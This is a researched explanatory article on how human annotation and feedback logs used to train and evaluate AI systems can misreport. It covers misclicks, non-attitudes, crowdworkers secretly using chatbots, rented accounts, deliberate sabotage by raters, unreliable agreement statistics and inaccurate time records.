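# Misreporting in human annotation and feedback logs used to train and audit AI systems

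## What does an annotation log record, and in what ways can it be false?

Data annotation means attaching human judgments to raw material so that developers can use them to train or test an AI system. An annotator, also called a rater, might draw a box around each pedestrian in a photograph, score an essay against a rubric, or read two chatbot answers and pick the better one. The annotation log records the labels, and often also the annotator's identity, the reasons for the labels, times, and statements about how the annotator did the work. Misreporting is any log entry that does not match what the annotator judged or did, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

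Much of this work goes to contractors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA for which more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared chatbot answers. Two outside firms, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed them. Annotators on labelling platforms often know little about the purpose of the work. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the campaign group Privacy International that draws largely on press investigations, says some workers in Kenya did not know what their labels were for. It also says workers in Venezuela and Colombia reported strict timers, with unfinished tasks going back to the common pool. These accounts describe working conditions but do not measure how many labels were wrong.

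### One entry, field by field

In a hypothetical log entry, a user asks a chatbot to write a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and an annotator compares two draft answers, A and B.

| Field | Entry | One way it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator ID | R-0417 | The account holder's brother did the session |
| Item | No. 20981, answers A and B | The software swapped the two answers on screen and saved the original order |
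| Choice | B slightly better | The annotator meant A and hit the wrong button |
| Written reason | "B gives the date the heating failed; A leaves it out" | A chatbot wrote it |
| Confidence | 4 out of 5 | The annotator enters 4 on every item |
| Start and end | 14:02:10 to 14:09:40 | Five of those minutes went on a phone call |
| Statement | "I used no AI tool" | The annotator pasted both answers into a chatbot and asked which was better |

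Most of these fields have counterparts in real projects. The HelpSteer3 annotators rated each pair of responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The rules allowed them to search the web but not to use language models.

The entry "B slightly better" can be false for different reasons. Suppose R-0417 preferred A. If she clicked B because a supervisor had hinted that the client likes long answers, she knows the entry is false, and this is deliberate misreporting. If her finger slipped, or she came back from lunch and remembered the pair the wrong way round, the entry is just as false but unintentional, and this is misrecording.

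Low effort is harder to classify. Suppose an annotator skims the first line of two emails, A and B, finds B warmer and clicks B. The recorded choice is true because it matches her judgment. Any falsehood would be in entries that imply she read both emails in full, such as a written reason about a date she never looked for. If she looked at neither email and clicked B because the button was closer, she made no judgment for the choice to match.

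Even a careful annotator may read both emails twice and have no preference, but the form has no option for that. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, states that annotators had to choose one of the two responses, and the HelpSteer3 scale has no midpoint either. Her click is then a non-attitude, an answer from someone with no opinion on the question. If she does prefer B while four colleagues prefer A, her entry is true and records an honest disagreement.

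People sometimes give answers without having opinions, though how often is hard to say. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers collected 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The share of non-attitudes (57%) cannot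 be generalized to all annotation, because the researchers selected cases with clashing scores and classified them by their own reading of the content. Careless clicking could also produce such different scores for a greeting.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers from annotation teams. They distinguish annotators' errors from problems caused by ambiguous instructions or by data that cannot settle the question. If the guideline for the boiler email doesn't say whether a short answer beats a full one, the annotator has to guess. They also treat the annotator's identity as a separate problem. A chatbot's label may be sensible, but it is not evidence of what a human prefers, so a false "I used no AI tool" can invalidate an entry whose choice field looks fine.

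Crowdwork researchers have written a lot about people who game the task, but the ten interviewees more often blamed good-faith mistakes, which they traced to tiredness and to shortcuts such as judging a text's mood by its keywords. All ten were researchers in North America, and people on piece rates may behave differently. The remedy depends on the cause. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers often treat every low-agreement label as an error and refuse to pay for it, which does not fix an ambiguous instruction.

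### From the entry to a trained system

Such comparisons are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. Annotators rank a model's answers. If several people judged the same item, the developer aggregates their rankings. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the resulting rankings so that it can score any answer. The developer then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

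Aggregation discards most of the log. Suppose five annotators score the boiler emails on a scale from −3 ("A much better") to +3 ("B much better"). They give +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, and R-0417 is one of the two who gave +1. Under the HelpSteer3 rules, the developer keeps the three scores closest to each other (+2, +1, +1), averages them to 1.33 and rounds to 1. The result does not show that two annotators preferred A. The rules also remove any item whose three closest scores are more than two points apart, and any item for which at least one annotator found neither answer valid.

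A preference label records which answer won. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* converts each HelpSteer3 item into a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. It drops the written reasons, the individual scores and the strength of the preference, so "slightly better" and "much better" yield the same pair. For a tie, it uses the same answer as both chosen and rejected and prints a warning. This code prepares data for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Other pipelines keep more information. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its own models, describes comparisons for image tasks that include a seven-point rating and, if the annotator chose to write one, a corrected version of the winning answer.

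A reward model usually learns from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that A is chosen. Equal scores give 0.50, and a one-point lead for A gives 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices recorded in the log.

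Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect a small bias in the log would have. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. Overall preference for that kind of answer then rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted score gap from 0 to about 0.12. The final training step can enlarge this effect. Developers penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, and at the theoretical optimum a score shift of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration, a shift of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3.

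The inputs are hypothetical, and the paper proposes a way to look for such a bias but does not measure one. The same arithmetic applies to any cause of error that pushes labels in one direction, and adding more annotators with the same bias does not remove the error. Random clicking instead pulls recorded preferences toward 0.50, which shrinks the score gap without reversing it.

### Labels as a yardstick

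Developers and auditors also use human labels to measure systems, sometimes as the answer key for a benchmark. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) takes 6,858 votes from a public site where users prompt two hidden models, try out the websites the models build, and vote for one. It treats these votes as ground truth and scores AI judges on how well they predict them. If a voter preferred site A but misclicked, a judge that correctly favours A is marked wrong. The researchers removed ties and kept only votes from users who had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the websites. Removing ties excludes people who reported having no preference, but not those who had none and voted for a site anyway. The time filter uses elapsed time as a sign of attention.

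Harm ratings serve a similar purpose in safety testing. PluriHarms is a public dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the annotators who rated similar prompts least consistently, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't show that they were right, because an annotator who enters 100 for everything is perfectly consistent, and people who rate near the top of a bounded scale have less room to vary.

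Research papers often base their main claim on human evaluations, in which people grade a new model's output. Logs can also record reviews of annotators' work. For *CroissantMiner* (2026), a project on extracting facts about datasets from research papers, annotators checked values that an AI model had filled in. At least three people checked each cell of a grid, and senior reviewers settled the 140 cells that had no majority. In any such arrangement, an annotator can accept the pre-filled value without opening the paper, and a reviewer can approve the annotator's verdict without opening it either. The log entry for the review can therefore be false in the same ways as the annotator's entry, while making that entry look better supported than it is.

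### Agreement, accuracy and disagreement

The usual test of quality is inter-annotator agreement: how often different annotators give the same answer to the same item. The raw percentage flatters, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed share of agreement is p_o, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. If two annotators agree on 80% of items and each uses two labels equally often, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If both instead label 90% of items "harmless", p_e rises to 0.82, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11.

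*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem among its own human coders. For some lopsided categories, their percentage agreement was high, but their score on a related chance-corrected measure was low, and in one case negative.

A published kappa also depends on how the data were filtered beforehand. HelpSteer3 has a weighted kappa (a version that counts large disagreements more heavily) of 0.89, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to the removal of outlying scores and contested items. Keeping only the three most similar scores out of five tends to raise measured agreement.

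An agreement score of 0.89, even if reported truthfully, would not show that the labels are right. Two annotators can agree because they misread the guideline in the same way or pasted the item into the same chatbot. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew this, but teams still pursued high agreement because outsiders treat it as a sign of validity. Gold questions, which have known answers, come closer to testing accuracy, while test-retest agreement measures whether one annotator gives the same answer twice.

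Whether a dissenting label is an error depends on what the developer wants from annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public. If a guideline states that the shorter of two adequate emails wins, R-0417's vote for the longer one is a mistake. If the developer wants to know what users like, the same vote is good data about a minority taste, and discarding it as an outlier makes the dataset less accurate. Annotators may also be answering different questions without knowing it. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading with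 complete consistency.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders seldom get the information needed to tell these cases apart. NVIDIA's catalogue describes a HelpSteer3 item as a domain, a language, the conversation, two responses, an overall score and up to three individual scores with reasons. It lists no annotator ID or times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that timestamps are often available, but rater IDs are not reliably available. Datasets usually omit the items an annotator saw earlier, time on task, breaks, workload, and how the platform assigned the work. Ghafouri and colleagues write that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or temporal metadata needed to measure non-attitudes. These two accounts of timing may differ less than they appear to, since a timestamp for when an answer arrived does not show how long the annotator worked on it.

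Sometimes even agreement between labellers can't be measured. In Reddit TL;DR, a public dataset of comparisons between summaries, most items have only one labeller, so *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) could use only the small part with two or more.

These gaps make some checks impossible. Without annotator IDs, 500 wrong labels from one careless person look the same as one mistake each by 500 people. Without the order of items, nobody can test whether the labels got worse toward the end of a shift. Without a record of breaks, nobody can tell whether the seven and a half minutes on the boiler email were spent reading closely or mostly on a phone call. The web-development votes in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* passed a filter on time spent, but the paper's description of each data point does not include that time. If that description is complete, another researcher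 could not try a stricter cut-off.

Published papers report only some details of how annotation was done. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks and gave some account of the annotators' expertise for 86.5%, but they reported training for only 18.7%, language proficiency for 24.0% and released guidelines for 34.1%. Studies that used people to evaluate models documented less than studies that built datasets. The sample favours papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting elsewhere may be worse. Some annotators may also have received training that the papers did not report. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of 16 evaluation resources, also found that information about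 annotators was among the less consistently documented items.

Some projects publish more detail about their annotators. *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of look-alike animal photographs, includes pseudonymous annotator IDs, questionnaire answers and data for computing each annotator's average time and consistency. *CroissantMiner* publishes individual ratings with each annotator's pseudonym, role, experience and workload. The large commercial logs have no comparable public columns. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that annotators' preferences shift as they see more distressing material, but concede that the most direct test requires proprietary data on individual raters.

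## How often do annotators report work they did not do themselves?

Outsiders cannot see commercial annotation logs, so the measured rates come from crowdwork platforms, which are websites where anyone can post small paid tasks. On these sites, researchers can set their own task, record what workers do on the page, and compare the results with work done before chatbots existed. The main measurements cover people who write summaries. For people who rate chatbot answers for AI companies, the evidence consists of press interviews, leaked documents and undercover tests.

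### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words. They paid $1 per summary and expected each to take four minutes. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

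The researchers had borrowed the task from an experiment published in 2019, so they already had summaries that no chatbot could have written. They used 128 of these, the original abstracts and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into human-written and machine-written. It was right 99% of the time on test texts. They then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely machine-written than not, including 15 (33%) that it rated at least 98% likely to be machine-written. The often-cited range of 33–46% comes from these two cut-offs. Because the sample is small, the statistical margins around the two figures stretch from 20% to 61%.

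The task page also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the researchers left out of the classifier and used afterwards to check its results. Workers had typed five summaries entirely in the answer box, and the classifier rated all five as human at the strict cut-off. The other 41 involved pasting. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, since many workers pasted in chunks of the abstract. But 13 summaries had less than 10% overlap with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of them. A chatbot is the most likely source of such text, though a worker could also have drafted a summary in a word processor and pasted it in.

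### The follow-up on Prolific

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. Their newly trained classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries as written with a large language model. Two other estimates, which accounted for the classifier's uncertainty and errors, were about 35%.

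The usual way to correct for such errors is

true share = (f − a) / (d − a)

where f is the share of texts the classifier flags, a is the share of human texts it flags wrongly, and d is the share of machine texts it catches. Suppose a is 1% and d is 92% (invented figures). A flagged share of 33.3% then implies a true share of 35.5%. The weak point is that researchers estimate a and d on texts whose origin they know, and workers may behave differently. If workers reword what the chatbot gives them and d falls to 60%, the true share rises to 55%. An error in the other direction is also possible. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% from workers who had not. If every flag in the group that copied nothing was a false alarm, a is 9% and the estimate drops to 29%.

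The researchers had not told workers in either sample to avoid AI, so neither sample measures cheating. A worker who pasted the abstract into ChatGPT broke no stated rule and signed no false statement, but a reader of the log who took the summary for human writing would still be mistaken.

In their next experiment, on 23 July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the task. This time they asked some workers directly not to use AI, asked others indirectly by telling them to use their own words, and made no request of the rest. They also made it harder for some workers to use a chatbot, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Afterwards they asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Each cell below gives the classifier's estimate, then the share of workers who admitted use.

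| | No obstacle | Abstract as image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% / 15.8% | 21.5% / 10.4% | 24.1% / 4.9% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% / 13.2% | 19.8% / 6.6% | 19.3% / 3.6% |
| Direct request | 24.0% / 3.0% | 15.9% / 6.6% | 15.8% / 9.1% |

Asking workers not to use a language model and adding an obstacle to using one cut estimated use by almost half. About one worker in six apparently still used one despite both measures, and the share was closer to one in four when workers were asked but faced no obstacle. Of the published figures, these come closest to measuring how often workers knowingly break the rules.

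When workers faced no obstacle, the direct request reduced admissions from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Workers may mostly have learned from the request what not to admit. But each group had about 80 workers, so 3.0% is two or three people, and where the researchers had disabled pasting, admissions were higher with the direct request than without it.

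A firmer test of honesty uses the 31 workers who left strong signs of AI use, either by finishing implausibly fast or by pasting in traces of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it. If the signs were right, the other 20 failed to disclose their AI use, and any who denied it were deliberately misreporting. Another 31 workers admitted using AI although neither those signs nor the classifier had identified them, so self-reports and detection both miss many users. The workers who left strong signs are also too few, and too careless about leaving traces, to show how often online workers lie in general.

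Checking for poor quality would not have identified the AI users. Summaries that the classifier flagged kept 40.1% of the essential keywords from the abstract, against 31.2% for those it rated as human, and were much more similar to one another. Among summaries rated as human, the direct request lowered keyword retention by 6.2%. A developer who checks only summary quality would therefore favour the workers who broke the rule, and would get a narrower and partly artificial picture of how people summarise.

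### What researchers have seen since

The 2023 figures are now dated, as Veselovsky and colleagues expected. When they wrote, chatbots were already gaining the ability to read images, and new tools let people call a model on selected text without copying it, so the obstacles they tested are probably weaker now. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. That is about twice the share who admitted use in the unrestricted version of the summary task, but the tasks and questions differ, so the gap does not establish a trend.

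Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 155 whose answers they kept, 100 had collected free text through crowdwork, and 44 of those 100 had noticed AI-generated responses. The share of researchers who noticed AI use is little guide to the share of workers who used it. If each of the 100 had collected 1,000 answers and 44 had spotted one AI-generated answer each, the survey result would be the same, but AI use would have been detected in less than 0.05% of answers.

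By contrast, undetected AI use would lead the survey to understate how common it is. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed AI use. They may have run more studies or know better what to look for. The 44 researchers who had noticed AI use relied mostly on the style of the text and unusually fast completion, but according to the survey, reliable detection in this setting is not yet feasible. Nine of the 44 said that workers had told them about the AI use unprompted, so workers do report some of it truthfully.

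Of the 44 researchers who suspected AI text, 56.8% excluded it, 27.3% kept it with a label, and 13.6% kept it without any special treatment (they could name more than one approach). Some published datasets may therefore contain answers that their creators suspected were AI-generated. Nine of the 155 survey respondents also said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, though the organisers had not asked them to avoid it.

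### Reports from commercial AI training

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation into contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had lost their places for using AI. One described colleagues using it "all the time" and said that, in a group of thousands, many had been caught. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

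Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies people for such projects. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Its statement supports the contractors' accounts of the rule and the penalty but includes no numbers.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, said they either paid no attention and chose answers at random or purposely chose the worst one to sabotage the training. Both are deliberate misreporting, and neither involves using AI. Random choices only dilute the recorded preferences, but reliably choosing the worse answer reverses them. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating, but other raters can outvote a saboteur only on items they have rated too.

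New Scientist had reported on AI use among trainers a few months earlier. *Coprophagia Is Bad For You* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes the opening of the article, in which several whistleblowers say that people hired to talk to and test new models are having chatbots do it. The magazine called the practice seemingly widespread. According to HuffPost Greece's summary of the article, a worker called "Alice" said every company she had worked for had clear rules on AI use and visibly tried to catch offenders, but she did not think they could stop it. "Bob" had used AI against the rules before his employer promoted him to a job that involved finding others who did. He said managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

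Bob's account complicates any count of misreporting, because the log would look the same under a tolerant manager as under a strict one. If the manager tolerates AI help, an annotator who uses it may think of it as an open secret and may not regard ticking the "no AI" box as a lie. Under a strict manager, the same tick is plainly deceptive.

### Work under someone else's name

An annotator can also hand the work to another person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market on Facebook and WhatsApp for accounts at Outlier, a platform owned by the annotation company Scale AI. Outlier pays people according to their country, so an account in Canada or Italy pays more than one in Kenya. Some workers buy or rent an account from a higher-paying country. Others do the tasks for the account holder, and the two split the pay.

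The investigators posed as buyers and sellers. One, as a Romanian account owner, offered workers 40% of an account's earnings and heard from six people in Kenya. One showed the investigator a Canadian account he said he had worked on the week before, and said its owner gave him 50%. Another sent images from an Italian account. A man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

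Some account sales are scams. An investigator paid $100 in two instalments for an Outlier account, but the seller then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. Advertisements therefore overstate how many accounts change hands, and sellers' own claims may too, such as one man's claim that he prepares ten false accounts a day. The investigators stopped before completing a false registration, so they did not test whether Outlier would have accepted it. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts, but it did not say whether it could be certain that account holders did their own work.

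A rented account makes the identity field false, but the labels may still be good. Several of the Kenyan workers offered skills in mathematics or science, though one said that owners lost their accounts because people submitted poor work. A Kenyan mathematician who checks a proof on an Italian account can produce a sound label under the wrong name. The false identity does more harm when the developer wants to know what people in Italy prefer. It also makes any check that relies on the annotator ID less reliable. If three people share one account, a test-retest check may compare labels from two different people.

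A 2023 article by the journalist Josh Dzieza, quoted on DSHR's Blog, describes a Kenyan annotator who began running several accounts in several countries after a platform suspended his account for reasons he did not understand. He used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes and said he got high marks for quality. When Dzieza spoke to him, he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria.

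### Why people do it

Pay is the reason that comes up most often. The market in accounts depends on differences in pay between countries and on a supply of trained people without legitimate work. For example, Scale AI's platform Remotasks operated on a large scale in Kenya until it shut down there in March 2024. The other complaint is that the work pays badly in every country. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that some of Outlier's British job advertisements offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour. Alice told New Scientist that she felt no guilt, and *"AI Inbreeding" Is Making An Already Bad Problem Even Worse*, in the newsletter Planet Earth and Beyond, quotes her explanation: "If these companies want quality data, then they should offer quality contracts."

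Low pay can't fully explain misreporting. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, in the International Business Times, mentions reported rates of more than $50 an hour on some assignments connected with OpenAI. A high rate can also strengthen the temptation to misreport, because workers on a fixed fee per task earn more by finishing sooner and those on good contracts have more to lose from a bad review.

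"Carol", another of New Scientist's interviewees, began by having a chatbot check her work against the project's guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put all her work through a chatbot. By the time of the interview, she was using one model to help invent scenarios and another to help produce the accompanying files. She felt somewhat guilty about it.

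Time limits put pressure on annotators, but the evidence that they cause cheating is indirect. DSHR's Blog quotes a Guardian report in which a rater of Google's AI products, who worked for the contractor GlobalLogic, described panic attacks from having to complete dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. Shortcuts would be attractive under these conditions, but the passage does not say that she used AI or skipped any work.

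Contractors also described boredom with the work and objections to it in interviews with Cox. The contractor with the termination letter said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work or sense of contributing to society. The contractor who picked the worst answers had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at all. Better pay might help the first contractor, but it would not obviously stop the second, who wanted the training to fail.

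Some workers may also use chatbots out of habit, without consciously deciding to. In the Prolific experiment, workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7% more likely to use it for the summary task, and younger workers used it somewhat more than older ones.

### Checking, translating and replacing

Some workers argue that a blanket ban treats legitimate help as fraud, and their case is strongest for error-checking. Suppose an annotator reads both boiler emails, decides that B is better, and asks a chatbot only whether she has overlooked a rule in a 40-page guideline. The judgment is still hers, and the label may be more accurate. Similarly, an annotator who reasons in Swahili and uses software to translate her comment into English is still reporting her own view. One of the OpenAI project documents that Cox obtained forbids contractors who review others' work from using AI even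 for this, and it also names the writing assistant Grammarly. Under such a rule, a worker who corrects her grammar with Grammarly and ticks "no AI" makes a false statement, even though the judgment is her own.

Veselovsky and colleagues also warn against equating AI use with cheating, and ask whether text written with a spellchecker counts as synthetic. But Carol's use of AI went from checking to help with the content itself, and a log that records only the finished work would not show when that changed.

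The companies' main reason for a ban is that they are paying for human judgment. Mercor says it hires people for their expertise. If an annotator passes the question to a chatbot, the developer could have asked the chatbot directly, probably more cheaply, and would have known where the answer came from. Using a chatbot can also compromise users' privacy, though Mercor doesn't mention this in its statement. Some of the OpenAI contractors read real users' conversations, and pasting one into an outside chatbot would share any personal information in it.

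Several of the press reports emphasize another worry, "model collapse", which is a loss of quality and variety in models that learn from other models' output. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, whom New Scientist also interviewed, called it a worst case that probably doesn't happen in practice, since he thinks even 10% human data is enough to avoid it. For preference labels, a more direct risk is that a chatbot used in place of annotators applies its own preferences to every item, across every account where it is used. A developer who believes the labels are human would then train the next model toward those preferences.

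### Why there is still no rate for preference labels

The 33–46% estimate from Mechanical Turk may not apply to people who compare chatbot answers. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarisation because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model, and they say it is unclear whether the result extends to tasks where AI is less useful. Clicking A or B takes a second, compared with minutes to write 100 words, so a chatbot saves an annotator little time on short answers. It could save half an hour on two long answers about organic chemistry, so the incentive to use one varies within a single project.

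The method of measurement doesn't transfer to preference choices either, because a classifier needs text and a click on "B slightly better" contains none. Where the project asks for a written reason, researchers could test that, but the reason and the choice may have different origins. One annotator might choose for herself and have ChatGPT write the 50-word justification, while another might ask ChatGPT which answer is better and then explain the choice in her own words. If chatbots wrote 30% of the reasons in a log, the share of delegated choices could therefore be lower or higher.

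The 2023 studies recruited people for one short task and mostly left them free to use AI, while commercial projects may keep experts for months under contracts that ban AI, with reviewers who check for it. The ban and the reviews might make delegation rarer, but contractors who do the same work every day also have more reason to find a shortcut and more practice at hiding it.

Interviews cannot show how common this misreporting is, because journalists do not choose their sources at random. 404 Media asks prompt reviewers to get in touch, and people with a grievance or a confession are more likely to respond than people with nothing to report. Workers who break a rule may also believe that everyone does. In a project with 10,000 contractors, "tons" of people caught could mean 50 (0.5%) or 1,000 (10%). If a company published a count of dismissals, it would depend on how hard its reviewers had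 looked for violations.

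## Can recorded working time be trusted?

Companies use recorded time to calculate pay, to flag people who seem to rush, and to estimate how hard a task is. The simplest record is elapsed time, the gap between opening an item and submitting it. In the hypothetical entry on the boiler emails, that gap is seven and a half minutes, and R-0417 spent five of them on the phone. Focus time counts only the minutes when the task's browser tab is in view, so it would also be seven and a half minutes if she left the tab in view during the call. A timer she starts and stops herself would show two and a half minutes if she remembered to pause it during the call. If someone asked her that evening how long she had worked on the item, she might guess five minutes.

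### Which measure workers judged correct

*TurkScanner* (Saito, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) compared these four measures on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In October 2018, 84 workers installed a browser extension and kept doing their usual paid tasks for up to ten days. After each task, workers used a pop-up to choose the most accurate recorded time or type in a different one. The researchers removed workers who used automated scripts, tasks with abnormal times and most of the records from three overrepresented groups of tasks, which left 7,608 tasks.

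| Measure | What it misses or wrongly includes | Chosen as most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Includes coffee breaks and email | 50.0% |
| Button time, which the worker starts and stops | Goes wrong if the worker forgets the button | 33.2% |
| Focus time | Misses work in other tabs, such as web searches | 9.8% |
| Time the worker types in afterwards | Depends on the worker's memory | 7.0% |

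The researchers had expected workers to pick button time as the most accurate more often than any other measure. Workers used the button on 92.5% of tasks, partly because a black screen covered the task until they clicked. But they stopped the timer mid-task in only 89 of the 7,037 tasks where they had used the button. When workers chose button time as the most accurate, it was within five seconds of elapsed time in 72.5% of cases and within ten seconds in 85.1%. Including the tasks where workers chose elapsed time, elapsed time was right or within ten seconds of right in at least 78% of tasks, by the workers' own judgment.

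That is fairly good for such a crude measure, but half of these tasks took less than two and a half minutes, which left little time for interruptions such as phone calls. The workers' judgment is also hard to check. They may have taken few breaks, or they may have forgotten to pause the timer and then accepted its reading. Saito and colleagues had no record of cursor movements or typing to show which happened. They also paid a flat five cents for using the timer and another five for answering the pop-up, so the workers, unlike annotators whose pay or job depends on the recorded time, had no reason to report a longer or shorter one.

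Focus time can be less accurate than elapsed time for careful work, even though it seems stricter. It leaves out the minutes an annotator spends in a second tab checking a chatbot's claim about tenancy law. Trackers that measure typing have a similar flaw. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week describes a worker who lost six hours' pay on a completed project because screenshots had captured too little keyboard activity during a task that was mostly reading. This is one second-hand complaint, but a tracker of this kind would penalise slow readers on any project.

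### Waiting before submitting

Some clients reject work that arrives too quickly, since speed can be a sign of carelessness. Workers can get around this rule by waiting before they submit. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed US Mechanical Turk workers and kept about 150 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. When a task had a minimum response time, 41.5% said they spent the extra time working on other things. Huang and colleagues also quote a forum post by a worker who had seen a warning that "speeders" would be rejected. The worker finished the survey, made lunch, checked some messages and then submitted.

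The survey measures how many workers do this, not how many tasks they do it on, and the sample was whoever saw the survey first. Workers' fear of rejection has some basis, since 22.4% said that a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. A worker whose task is rejected loses the fee and ends up with a lower approval rate, which many clients use to decide who can take their tasks. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work for speed alone unless no human could work that fast.

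A worker who waits may still have done the task well. The log accurately records the time between opening and submitting the item, but that time overstates how long she worked.

### Working past the limit

Limits on paid time push the record the other way. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work.

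One interviewee, who worked for the contractor Telus, said he had five minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours, and would be paid for only five minutes if he took ten. He was partly guessing at how the company calculated pay, but others described similar rules. A former worker on Outlier said that on some projects, tasks expired when their time ran out and workers were paid nothing for them. A freelance communications expert told the news site Bianet that her client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

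These accounts are better evidence of unpaid work than of false records. A platform could accurately log all ten minutes and pay for only five. The record becomes false if the software stops counting at the limit, or if the worker enters her own hours and leaves out those she expects the company to refuse. When a task expires, a log of completed work may omit the time spent on it. The average then excludes the slowest attempts, which makes the task look quicker than it was.

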